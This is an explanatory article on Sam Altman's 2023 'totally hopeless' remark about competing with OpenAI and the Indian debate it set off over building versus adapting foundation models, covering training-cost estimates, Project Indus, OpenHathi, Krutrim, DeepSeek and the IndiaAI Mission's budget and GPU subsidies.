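# Sam Altman's "totally hopeless" remark and India's debate over building its own foundation models

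## What Altman was asked in June 2023, what he said and how India reacted

In June 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, told an audience in New Delhi that it was "totally hopeless" to compete with his company on training foundation models. He added that it was their job to try anyway. The first part of his answer spread much more widely than the second. Within two weeks a government minister, the head of a large software company and a best-selling novelist had all responded to the remark. Indians have cited it ever since in debating whether their companies and government should pay to train large AI models of their own or adapt models trained by others to Indian languages and uses.

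*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a paper from Stanford University, coined the term "foundation model" for any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. One of its examples was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The first and usually most expensive stage of making such a model is pre-training. The model starts with random parameters and works through an enormous quantity of text, predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program adjusts the parameters to make these predictions slightly better. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, and later models have been trained on trillions. A pre-trained model can continue almost any text but does not yet work well as an assistant.

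Fine-tuning takes a finished model and trains it further, on far fewer examples, to fit it to a language, a task or a style. It takes much less computing than pre-training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions took about 0.2% as much computing as pre-training it. In the experiments of *AlpacaFarm* (2023), basic fine-tuning on 10,000 instructions took less than an hour on a single machine with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, the kind of chip on which AI models run. The effect can still be large. OpenAI's researchers reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that people preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times its size. But fine-tuning mostly directs abilities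 that the model gained in pre-training. On standard language tests, the instruction-trained versions of GPT-3 did little or no better than the original. Anyone who fine-tunes therefore depends on somebody else having pre-trained a model, which is the work Altman's remark was about.

### The exchange in New Delhi

The exchange took place at a public conversation that The Economic Times, an Indian business newspaper, hosted during Altman's world tour and later released as a podcast episode of more than an hour. Satyan Gajwani, vice chairman of the media company Times Internet, interviewed Altman in front of more than 200 people from internet companies, investment funds and government, according to IT Voice's *Job fears, ChatGPT5 timeline and 5 other things OpenAI CEO Sam Altman talked about*. Audience members then asked questions, among them Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist and former Google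 vice president for India and Southeast Asia.

Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman said startups with only $10 million were 'totally hopeless'* (2025) has the fullest transcription of the video clip. Anandan described India's start-up scene as vibrant and asked whether Altman saw a gap in AI that an Indian company might fill. He then asked whether a team of three very able Indian engineers could build "something truly substantial" with $10 million rather than $100 million. A second transcription, in Business Today's *People need to be humbled* (2025), also includes the $10 million figure in the question.

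Altman began, "the way this works is we're going to tell you", and continued, "it's totally hopeless to compete with us [OpenAI] on training foundation models". He added, "You shouldn't try, and it's your job to try anyway". The audience laughed when he said he believed both of those things. He then said he did think it was "pretty hopeless". In Business Today's version, that last sentence breaks off after the word "but".

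Altman's answer was partly a joke in which the leading company tells challengers to give up and they ignore it. It was also a sincere forecast, since he repeated it after the laugh. Anandan took it well. NDTV (2023) reported that he thanked Altman on Twitter for the clear answer, cited 5,000 years of Indian entrepreneurship and wrote, "We do intend to try."

Altman made the remark on Wednesday, 7 June 2023, though Zee News put it on Thursday, 8 June. Prakash (2023), in *Even OpenAI CEO Sam Altman thinks people are going a little too crazy*, also gave Thursday for another of his comments at the event, that AI was "wildly overhyped" in the short term. But Bloomberg's report of the event, Phartiyal (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research*, gives the day as Wednesday and is time-stamped 1:33 pm on 7 June in New York. That was just after 11 pm in Delhi, before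 Thursday had begun there. The confusion probably comes from Altman's second Delhi appearance the next day, which Inc42's *Looking To Invest In Indian Startups* distinguishes from the Wednesday event.

According to Bloomberg's report, Altman also said at the event that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea", a remark that the later debate almost entirely ignored. He said the main thing was to work out how to integrate AI into other services, which he thought governments were behind on, so he may not have meant that India should train a foundation model. He also said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was "pretty good" at perhaps the top 20 languages and "OK" at perhaps the top 100, and that OpenAI would push this much further. An Indian start-up that hoped to compete on local languages could have found this more discouraging than the "totally hopeless" remark.

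### "Challenge accepted"

The argument took off on 9 June, when C. P. Gurnani, chief executive of the software services company Tech Mahindra, posted the video on Twitter. He wrote that Altman had called it "pretty hopeless for Indian companies to try and compete with them", and replied "CHALLENGE ACCEPTED". About 4 million people saw the tweet, according to DailyAI. Commentators on Twitter were split between those who found Altman arrogant or tactless and those who thought he had given the right answer to an overly specific question. Tech Mahindra later built its own language model, Project Indus.

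As the story spread, its wording changed. NDTV left the $10 million out of Anandan's question and then referred to Altman's "claims that India is not capable" of building a tool like ChatGPT. Pradhan (2023), in *OpenAI CEO 'hopeless' comment to India, Tech Mahindra CEO responds*, misquoted Altman's answer as "completely hopeless to challenge us" and left the part about trying anyway out of the quotation. That part appeared only further down the article, in tweets that Anandan and Altman posted afterwards.

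Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for electronics and information technology, responded in an interview reported on 12 June in *We should not consider Sam Altman anything other than an important man* (Singh, 2023). He called Altman a bright man who deserved respect for his work, but said Altman "certainly doesn't have an understanding of India's capabilities in AI" and would not have the last word on India's aspirations. Chandrasekhar wanted start-ups and the wider industry, rather than the government, to create India's own AI capability, and added that India might end up doing so in partnership with Altman.

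The entrepreneurs Vivek Wadhwa and Vinita Gupta (2023) made the charge of arrogance at greatest length in September, in *Silicon Valley's elites can't be trusted with the future of AI*. They wrote that Altman had told a large audience, at an event they misdated to January, that India "was not capable of building a ChatGPT", and they countered that India had just landed a spacecraft on the Moon. They said Altman and his peers suffer from a "god complex". They proposed that India train a large open model on public or properly licensed data, and build a computing cloud for training that start-ups and researchers anywhere could use at cost. But they also put the price of training at "tens of millions of dollars for each model version", which supports Altman's answer to what Anandan had actually asked about, a team with $10 million.

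Some people defended Altman, though not always for his reasons. The novelist and columnist Chetan Bhagat wrote on 18 June, in *Sam Altman isn't totally wrong. Five reasons why India lags in innovation* (2023), that Indians should take the remark as a prompt, not an insult. Bhagat argues that Indian companies defer to seniority, that Indian society reveres the old over the new and distrusts scientific questioning, that investors prefer local copies of successful Western start-ups, and that unpopular opinions get too little room. He concludes from these reasons, none of which concerns the price of computing, that "we can't compete on innovation". These may be fair criticisms of Indian business, but Altman had not made them, and he had said the opposite eight days before the column.

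On 10 June, Altman replied to Gurnani on Twitter that his remark had been "really taken out of context". He wrote that Anandan's question had concerned taking on OpenAI with a budget of $10 million, which he still thought would not work, though he had told people to try anyway. He called it "the wrong question" and said the right one was "what a startup can do that's never been done before", adding that he had no doubt Indian start-ups could and would do such things. Gurnani accepted this at once, replying, "Thank you for clarifying. Point taken," as Dixit reported in *Taken out of context* (2023). The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Responds to Tech Mahindra CEO* concluded that Gurnani had "jumped the gun". On a return visit in February 2025, according to Storyboard18, Altman again suggested that the comment might have been taken out of context and tied it to the cost of staying at the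 frontier.

### Whether the complaint was fair

Altman's complaint that the coverage took his remark out of context was mostly fair. Anandan had specified $10 million, but several reports left the figure out of his question, and at least one cut the encouragement from Altman's answer. Gurnani's paraphrase referred to "Indian companies", some of which are very rich, instead of a three-person start-up.

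But Altman's account of the exchange is not quite accurate either. Anandan had asked about building something substantial. Altman turned this into a question about competing with OpenAI, so the "wrong question" was partly his own. His answer also didn't mention money. He began with "the way this works", which introduces a general rule, and his rule (we tell you it's hopeless, you try anyway) would apply just as well to a challenger with $100 million. Someone who concluded from the clip that Altman expected nobody in India to catch up with OpenAI had not misheard him, even if he had not strictly said so.

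It helps to separate three claims that people have drawn from the remark:

1. A start-up with $10 million cannot match OpenAI at training foundation models.
2. No Indian company can match OpenAI at it.
3. India cannot build a useful large model at all.

Altman defended only the claim about the $10 million start-up. Gurnani's tweet credited him with the claim about Indian companies in general. NDTV, Wadhwa and Gupta came close to crediting him with the claim that India cannot build anything useful. Nothing he said supports that, and he had just spoken favorably of a national AI effort. The three claims also need different evidence. The start-up claim can be checked largely by arithmetic. One good Indian model would refute the claim about India, even if it did not beat OpenAI.

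### What $10 million bought in 2023

The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a rule of thumb for it. Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Hence:

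training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI calculated it the same way in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. The calculation leaves out the attention operation, which typically accounts for less than a tenth of the total.

Now take the $10 million and spend all of it on renting A100s, a standard chip for such work at the time. Assume a price of $1.50 per GPU-hour. The money then rents about 6.7 million GPU-hours, which is roughly 3,100 chips running day and night for three months. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, and no real training run keeps it that busy, so assume 40% of the maximum, or about 125 trillion. Then:

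6.7 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The assumed price and utilisation can be checked against BLOOM, an open multilingual model about the size of GPT-3. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts BLOOM's final training run at 1.16 million A100-hours and the cost of renting them at $1.99 million, or $1.71 an hour. BLOOM's developers ran their chips at 48% of maximum performance. Using these two figures barely changes the answer, because the higher price and better utilisation nearly cancel out.

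So $10 million bought nearly ten times the computing that went into GPT-3, but OpenAI had moved on to GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues estimate GPT-4's cost from the hardware, since nobody outside OpenAI knows the exact figure.

| Model | Cost of the final training run | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | about $1 million | the formula, at the 2023 prices assumed above |
| BLOOM | $1.2 million to $2 million | the project's grant; rental prices |
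| OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3) | $2 million | the developers' logbook |
| GPT-4 | $40 million | wear on OpenAI's hardware, plus energy |

Given the error range that Cottier and colleagues attach to such estimates, the true GPT-4 figure could be anywhere from about $12 million to $160 million. Even the low end exceeds the budget of Anandan's three engineers. The figure is also for a developer that owns its chips. A start-up would have to rent them, which cost about twice as much across the models in the study. Buying the hardware behind GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million.

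The calculation so far is too generous to the start-up because it spends the whole $10 million on one successful run. Real projects also pay for experiments, smaller trial models and failed runs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a project's total computing is between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, with a middle value of 2.2. Three engineers would cost about $1 million a year at the study's median of $330,000 each, a figure for American laboratories that includes shares. Dividing the remaining $9 million by 2.2 leaves about $4 million for the final run, enough to train GPT-3 four times. Data would also cost money, but the study does not estimate how much. On the same whole-project basis, GPT-4 used up about $90 million of hardware value, excluding salaries, and OpenAI listed 284 contributors to it, compared with 25 for GPT-3. Catching up was also getting more expensive, as the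 cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

On money alone, then, Altman was right about the $10 million start-up, which had about a tenth of the budget it needed. But this estimate counts operations and doesn't measure how good the resulting model is. Kaplan and colleagues found that models improve quite predictably with more computing. In their fit, ten times the computing lowers a model's prediction error by about 11%, provided the developer splits it well between a bigger model and more text. That finding covers only one family of methods, however. A team that found a way to get more out of each operation could close part of the gap without spending more, and no calculation from 2023 prices could have ruled that out.

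The same figures are strong evidence that India could have built a large model. BLOOM was built with a grant of about €3 million, and Meta's logbook shows that a model of GPT-3's size could be trained with $2 million of rented computing. Plenty of Indian companies could have found that much in June 2023. The result might not have been useful, since neither a model's size nor its budget guarantees that people will want to use it. Matching GPT-4 would have cost over $100 million, including staff, and matching OpenAI's next model would have cost more. That is a large sum, but a big company could have found it, so the claim that no Indian company could compete was a guess about who would be willing to pay.

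## The first Indian models and the case for adapting foreign ones, 2023–2024

An Indian company that wanted a model for Hindi had several options besides taking on OpenAI. In rough order of cost, it could:

1. call a foreign model over the internet and pay for each token;
2. fine-tune an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify;
3. continue the pre-training of an open-weight model on Indian text, usually after adding Indian words to its vocabulary;
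4. train a model from scratch, starting from random parameters, on a design that others had published;
5. try to match the frontier models, the most capable in the world at the time.

Altman's remark was about training a model from scratch, the most expensive option. Indian teams mostly adapted existing models instead. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), a paper on a small Hindi model, describes fine-tuning large foreign models as common and training from scratch on Hindi text as rarer. Nemotron-4-Mini-Hindi falls between the two. Its developers took an English-centred model and trained it on a further 400 billion tokens, half of them Hindi.

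People often confuse these categories. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025), a survey of 28 models, lists OpenHathi as pre-trained from scratch, but Sarvam AI's *OpenHathi Series* (2023) explains that the developers started with Llama 2, a model Meta gives away. The mistake matters because a model built on Llama contains work Meta paid for, so it isn't evidence that its developers could have done that work themselves.

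| Model | Starting point | Parameters | Text used in pre-training | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Indus (Tech Mahindra) | from scratch | 1.2 billion | 22 billion tokens | $400,000, or "less than five million dollars" |
| OpenHathi (Sarvam AI) | Llama 2 | 7 billion | at least 2.5 billion tokens, plus translated Wikipedia | none |
| Krutrim-1 (Krutrim) | from scratch | 7 billion | 2 trillion tokens | none |

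### Project Indus

Tech Mahindra's research arm, Makers Lab, built Project Indus after Gurnani publicly accepted Altman's "challenge". Tech Mahindra's *The Indus Project* describes an early version with 539 million parameters. The released model is about twice that size and has a design similar to that of GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3. It covers Hindi and 37 dialects. Most of these dialects have little text on the internet, so the team sent people to villages and digitised old books, and the public submitted 150,000 samples online.

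Gurnani told a conference in Bangalore in 2024 that the team had spent "less than five million dollars" and five months on the model, according to Newsweek's *Sam Altman Said India Couldn't Build a ChatGPT Competitor. It Just Did*. In a case study by the chip company Intel (2025), Nikhil Malhotra, who led the work, put total spending to date at only $400,000 and credited Intel's support for part of the saving.

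Very little of either sum can have been spent on computing. By the formula used for GPT-3, the pre-training took 6 × 1.2 billion × 22 billion, or about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one two-thousandth of what GPT-3 took. At the A100 price and speed assumed earlier, a single pass through the text would need about 350 GPU-hours and cost roughly $500. The team had 48 A100s from a government computing centre, which could finish such a pass in a working day. Real training is less efficient and includes failed runs, but even a hundred times the estimate would be only $50,000. The rest was presumably spent on staff and collecting the dialects.

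The model's test results are weak. Makers Lab's own model page, *Indus-1.1B-IT*, reports 23% on MMLU, an exam with four choices per question, and just under 50% on Winogrande, which has two. Both scores are no better than guessing. Those tests are in English and hardly fair to a Hindi model, but in Hindi it answered only 36% of easy school science questions and 22% of harder ones correctly. Malhotra called its performance on Indian-language tests competitive for its size, and it does run at a usable speed on a server without GPUs, as he intended. Even so, Newsweek's headline was wrong, because Tech Mahindra had shown that it could pre-train a small Hindi model for little money, which Altman had never denied.

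### OpenHathi

Sarvam AI, a start-up founded by Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar, published OpenHathi in December 2023. The company wanted to find out how to add a language to an existing model with limited resources. Llama 2 could produce Hindi script, but Meta had trained it on little if any Hindi.

The team first added 16,000 Hindi tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000. The parameters for these new tokens started out random, so the model had to learn what the tokens meant. The team machine-translated 1.25 billion tokens each of Hindi and English text and trained the model to recover the original from the translation. Next they trained it on passages, mainly from Wikipedia, in which the sentences alternated between Hindi and English. To predict an English word, the model had to use the Hindi sentence before it, which the team hoped would teach it to relate the two languages. Throughout,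 they trained a small set of added parameters (a low-rank adapter) and left most of the original model unchanged to preserve its English, and its English scores fell only slightly.

After fine-tuning for translation, the model translated between Hindi and English better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, by Sarvam AI's own measurements. It did less well in general conversation, where its answers to questions translated into Hindi beat GPT-3.5's only 12% of the time. That rose to 40% when it wrote each answer in English first and then translated it into Hindi. Much of the model's ability in Hindi evidently still came from the English text that Meta had trained it on. This inherited ability makes adapting a foreign model attractive, but relying on it limits how independent the result can be.

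Sarvam later trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch, arguing in *Sarvam 1* that adapted models handled Indian scripts inefficiently and lacked good training data. It then returned to adaptation with Sarvam-M, which it developed from a model by the French company Mistral, according to NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m* (2025).

### Krutrim

Bhavish Aggarwal, who founded the ride-hailing company Ola, took Altman's remark more personally than most. He said on a podcast that Altman had come to India and told it "Tumse na ho payega" (you won't be able to do it), and that Indians would one day go to the Bay Area and say the same, according to Outlook Business' *Ola's Krutrim in Crisis*. Within months of Altman's visit, Aggarwal announced Krutrim, a venture to build AI models, chips and data centres. A first funding round of $50 million helped make it India's first AI unicorn, a start-up valued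 at $1 billion or more. The round was five times the $10 million budget in Anandan's question, not counting any money Aggarwal put in himself.

The company trained its first model, Krutrim-1, in 2023 and released it in January 2024. *Krutrim LLM* (Kallappa, Kamble and colleagues, 2025) reports a new tokenizer for Indian languages and about 10²³ FLOP of training, which agrees with the formula's result of 8.4 × 10²². The paper gives no cost, but renting that much computing would take about $280,000 at the 2023 prices used earlier. In English, Krutrim-1 narrowly beat the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, winning 10 of 16 tests and averaging 0.57 against 0.55. The developers left out two stronger models, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, because they had used far more computing.

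The paper's claims about Indian languages were bigger, but they are hard to trust. It reports that Krutrim-1 scored between 94% and 97% on judging whether a text is positive or negative in eight languages, while GPT-3.5 scored 50% in Bengali. But it lists the same seven GPT-3.5 scores for a translation test and a paraphrase test, which use different measures, so one set is almost certainly a copying error. When Krutrim retested the model to compare it with its successor, the model scored 65% on judging sentiment and 51%, about what guessing would give, on choosing the likelier of two causes or effects. The later tests covered more languages and gave the model no worked examples on these tasks, which may explain some of the fall. The company conceded that Krutrim-1 "left a lot to be desired for its users" and sometimes named other AI laboratories as its developer.

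Krutrim trained Krutrim-2 between December 2024 and January 2025. The model has 12 billion parameters and uses the architecture of Mistral-NeMo, an open-weight model. Krutrim says it pre-trained the model but doesn't say whether it started from random parameters or from Mistral's. Krutrim-2 did worse than Mistral-NeMo on English general knowledge (63% against 68%) and much better on Indian-language sentiment (95% against 70%). Continued pre-training often produces that pattern, but training from scratch on a larger share of Indian text could too, so Krutrim-2 could be either an adapted model or one trained from scratch.

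Few people used any of it. By December 2025 the company's assistant app, Kruti, had a little over 100,000 downloads on Google Play, while ChatGPT had over 110 million users in India. Outlook Business also found that the company's open models drew about a thousand downloads a month. Aggarwal had announced an investment of Rs 2,000 crore (20 billion rupees, or over $200 million) and promised to raise Rs 10,000 crore by the end of the year, but the larger sum had not arrived. About a dozen senior people had left. Former employees, most of them anonymous, blamed unrealistic deadlines and sudden changes of plan. One said that staff hired to collect data and train models suddenly had to build a search product on top of other people's models.

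The company cut more than 200 jobs in three rounds in 2025, many of them held by language specialists, according to Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal's Ola Krutrim Cuts 50 More Jobs*. It withdrew Kruti in April 2026, according to AIChief. By then it had also paused work on language models and chips, and its staff had shrunk from more than 550 in August 2025 to about 150 or 160, according to unnamed sources in Inc42's *Can Bhavish Aggarwal Drag Ola Krutrim Out Of The Rut?*. In May 2026 Krutrim presented itself as a cloud company that rents out computing for AI. Rediff's *How Krutrim Became India's First AI Unicorn* (2026) says the company reported its first annual profit and revenue of about Rs 300 crore for the year to March, three times the previous year's. A few months earlier, though, much of its revenue had come from other Ola companies. It cut another 20 to 25 jobs in July, according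 to HR Katha's *Krutrim reportedly cuts 20–25 jobs in second round of layoffs* (2026).

Altman would probably have predicted the outcome, but his point about money explains only part of it. Krutrim could afford to pre-train a model of Llama 2's class, but people had no reason to use it when better models were free, and Krutrim lacked the patience or money to keep improving it until they did.

### Nilekani's case against "one more LLM"

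Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the software company Infosys and led the creation of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, became the best-known advocate of adapting foreign models. At a Meta event in October 2024, he said that India's goal should not be "to build one more LLM", or large language model. "Let the big boys in the (Silicon) Valley do it," he said, according to NDTV's *Indian-Origin CEO Criticises "Awesome" Nandan Nilekani's "Wrong" Stance On AI* (2025). He said Indians would use those models to generate synthetic data and quickly train their own small models on it.

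"Foundation models are not the best use of your money," he said that December in Business Today's *'If India has $50 billion to spend...'* (2024). If India had $50 billion, he said, it should spend it on "compute, infrastructure, and AI cloud". Existing models could then serve Indian needs in health care, education and government. He later told the Raisina Dialogue, a conference in Delhi, that models were becoming commodities, according to a critical blog post, *The Wrong Scale*.

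This is a stronger position than "India can't do it", because it would hold even if India could. OpenHathi fits it well, and Sarvam thanked Nilekani for setting the company on its path. Krutrim ended up selling roughly what he had recommended buying. But the $50 billion figure makes the choice look starker than it was. It is more than 500 times the value of the hardware that OpenAI used up on the whole GPT-4 project. A country that spent that much on chips could train several large models and still have nearly all the computing left for other uses.

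N. R. Narayana Murthy, another founder of Infosys, instead doubted that India could currently build a large language model, because it lacked large databases and a structured approach to solving problems. This summary comes from a column written to refute him, *Breaking myths about India's AI capabilities* (2025), so it may not represent his view fairly. Figures from people who were trying to build models support his point about data. Kallappa and colleagues note that Indian languages make up about 1% of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, although India has 18% of the world's people. Sarvam counted about 150,000 Hindi Wikipedia articles, some 2% of the English number. The column offers Project Indus as a counterexample, but it is too small and too weak to settle the matter.

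### The case for building

Manish Gupta, who directed Google's research in India, said of Nilekani at the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November 2024, "He is not preaching what he practised." Gupta argued that with Aadhaar, Nilekani had built foundations before looking for uses. The comparison is imperfect because Meta was giving Llama away, while nobody abroad was offering India a free identity system.

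Aravind Srinivas, the Indian-born chief executive of Perplexity, an American AI search company, replied to Nilekani in January 2025, calling him "awesome" but "wrong on pushing Indians to ignore model training skills". He thought India needed both to train models and to build on existing ones. Srinivas said he had made the same mistake at Perplexity by assuming that training would be exorbitantly expensive, and cited ISRO, India's space agency, as proof that Indians could do difficult things cheaply. *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models*, a column in Outlook Business, likewise argued that building a useful model depended more on innovation than on endless resources.

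The argument about skills is plausible, since some skills are hard to learn any other way. Krutrim's team, for example, found that its model might fail to learn a language if the training text in that language was all short passages, a problem they had with Hindi, or all long ones, a problem they had with Gujarati. But the people who did the work hold this knowledge, and most of Krutrim's staff have since left. If they took it to other Indian companies, the country still has it, though Krutrim may have lost much of it.

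Others worried about control. India's government had already linked AI to a wider policy of self-reliance (AI Now Institute, 2024). Tanuj Bhojwani, the head of People+AI, a group that promotes AI for social good, warned in Outlook Business' *Changemakers 2024* that foreign companies would raise their prices once they needed to recover their costs, that customers would have to pay in dollars, and that bundling AI with cloud services would lock customers into both. This is a good argument against depending on a model that companies can only use over the internet. It has less force against an open-weight model, because nobody can raise the price of a copy that an Indian company already holds, although the next version may not be free. In March 2026, ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, still found opinion divided over whether India should build its own model or adapt existing ones.

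### What a Hindi sentence costs

The most concrete complaint about foreign models was that they cost more to use in Indian languages. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary. If that vocabulary comes mainly from English, a common English word will usually be a single token, while a Hindi word may break into many. Sarvam found in 2023 that the GPT and Llama tokenizers needed three to four times as many tokens for Hindi as for the same content in English. Its own tokenizer reduced the Hindi count by a factor of three to four and kept 70% of Hindi words whole.

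When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, it published exact token counts for one short greeting, in which the model gives its name, says it is a new type of language model and adds that it is nice to meet you.

| Tokenizer | Tokens in English | Tokens in Hindi | Hindi greetings that fit in 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 90 | 45 |
| Sarvam's, estimated from its reported saving | not estimated | 23 to 30 | 136 to 178 |
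| GPT-4o | 24 | 31 | 132 |

At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, processing a million of these greetings with GPT-4's tokenizer would cost $270 in English and $900 in Hindi. With Sarvam's tokenizer, the Hindi would cost between $230 and $300. The number of tokens also limits how much text a model can take in at once. Krutrim-1 had room for 4,096 tokens. If it had used GPT-4's tokenizer, it could have held 151 copies of the greeting in English but only 45 in Hindi.

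GPT-4o, released five months after OpenHathi, had a tokenizer that removed most of this penalty. Hindi had needed 3.3 times as many tokens as English and now needed 1.3 times as many, so a Hindi speaker using OpenAI's newest model had little to gain from an Indian tokenizer. Altman had said in Delhi that OpenAI would keep improving its service in other languages, and the new tokenizer was one such improvement.

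GPT-4o also handled Hindi well, which efficient tokens alone do not guarantee. In Krutrim's own comparison, GPT-4o beat Krutrim-2 on eight of ten sets of Indian-language tests, tied on one, and narrowly lost on translation into Indian languages. Krutrim-2 is small enough for a company to run on its own machines, which still matters to buyers who care about price or privacy. The language argument for building Indian models is stronger for dialects such as Bhojpuri and Magahi, for which the Project Indus team had to seek out text. But that text would be just as useful for adapting a foreign model as for building an Indian one.

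## DeepSeek, Altman's second answer and the IndiaAI Mission, from 2025

In December 2024 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that did about as well as GPT-4o on standard tests. DeepSeek put the cost of training it at $5.576 million, just over half the $10 million in Anandan's question. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 trained further to work through problems step by step before answering. That further training cost $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

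### What the $5.6 million covered

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) calculates a training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 96% of the hours and lasted less than two months on 2,048 chips.

The formula used earlier for GPT-3 offers a check. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of them for each token, so only 37 billion count:

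6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This works out to about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, a believable speed for an H800. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* also found it implausible that DeepSeek had misreported the cost.

By the earlier estimate, $10 million would have rented almost the same amount of computing in June 2023, so Anandan's three engineers could, on paper, have paid for V3's final training run. But they would not have known how to do it, and DeepSeek's report says the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying chips. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, which it shared with a trading firm, High-Flyer. That figure covers a whole laboratory's equipment, much of it used for other things, so it is no better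 than $5.6 million as the price of one model. If V3 had the typical ratio of total computing to final-run computing that Cottier and colleagues found, the project used about $12 million of computing.

Altman's claim about a $10 million start-up was therefore still true, but only barely. The broader claim that no Indian company could compete became much harder to defend, because Krutrim's first funding round would have covered the computing for four such projects and DeepSeek had now published its methods in detail.

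But DeepSeek also strengthened the case in India for adapting foreign models instead of building new ones. Anyone could download V3 for free, so companies taking that approach had a much better model to start from.

### What India concluded

Indian politicians and founders mostly drew the first lesson. Several Indian AI leaders said DeepSeek had inspired them, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, compared building a model to India's cheap Moon mission and asked why the country could not build one at a fraction of the usual cost, TelecomTalk reported. The comparison is partly fair, since clever engineering accounted for much of DeepSeek's saving. But even good engineers need AI chips, which India has to import.

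On 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, the ministry invited proposals for Indian foundation models. The government had planned to pay for such models well before R1. In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that 19% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget was for a centre that would develop them (Agrawal, 2024, *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute*), and the ministry had been seeking GPU suppliers since August. DeepSeek may have hurried the announcement, and it gave ministers a better answer to anyone who thought the plan hopeless.

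### Altman's second answer

Altman returned to Delhi on 5 February 2025 and discussed the 2023 remark on stage with Vaishnaw. According to Storyboard18, he said the remark had been about cost, "at a very specific time when there was a certain scaling thing". He still thought that staying at the frontier of pre-trained models was expensive, but said that small models, especially small reasoning models, had since made progress. These were not cheap to train either, he said, "but it's doable". He gave some of the credit to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one.

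He also said that the cost of a given level of intelligence fell about tenfold a year, while the cost of building the best models would keep rising exponentially. These statements are compatible, because a country could stay two years behind the frontier indefinitely even if its task got cheaper every year.

Altman withdrew less than the headlines suggested. He no longer presented the remark as a general rule about challengers, and he now said India should be a leader in small reasoning models, but he kept his forecast about the frontier. A week earlier, he had written on X, formerly Twitter, that R1 was "an impressive model" for its price, but that OpenAI would "obviously deliver much better models" and needed more computing than ever. Vishwakarma's *Sam Altman clarifies 'India's AI efforts hopeless' remark* reported that he now thought training AI models was within reach for countries like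 India, without limiting this to small models. The press thus made him sound more encouraging than he was, after making him sound too dismissive in 2023.

His advice also suited OpenAI. India had become its second-largest market, and a country that specialises in small distilled models still depends on others to train the large ones. DeepSeek avoided this dependence in part by distilling the reasoning of one of its own R1-series models into V3 during V3's final training.

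### How the IndiaAI Mission works

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore (about $1.2 billion) over five years, according to a ministerial reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of Parliament. Elets eGov's *IndiaAI Mission* lists how much of the money goes to each of the mission's seven "pillars" and to overheads.

| Pillar | Rs crore | Share |
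|---|---|---|
| Compute capacity | 4,563.36 | 44% |
| Innovation centre, which develops models | 1,971.37 | 19% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 19% |
| Skills and training | 882.94 | 9% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 7% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 2% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1% |

The government mostly subsidizes chip rentals rather than buying chips. Cloud companies bid to rent out the chips, and the lowest bid for each type sets the price that other bidders must match to join. Approved users rent from these companies, and the Mission pays up to 40% of the bill, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). By May 2025 companies had offered 34,333 GPUs, and the number later passed 38,000.

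Officials and reporters often quote a price of about Rs 65 (roughly 75 US cents) per GPU-hour. That is realistic for a team that can reserve chips for a year, but too low for short-term use of an H100, a chip suited to training large models. The lowest bid for an H100 in May 2025 was Rs 153 an hour, or Rs 92 after the subsidy. veda.ng, a site that has compared the Mission's claims with its published figures, objects that Rs 65 is the price of entry-level chips. This is slightly overstated, because in the January bids eight H200s, a newer chip, cost Rs 785 an hour for the set when reserved for a year, which is Rs 98 each, or Rs 59 after a 40% subsidy.

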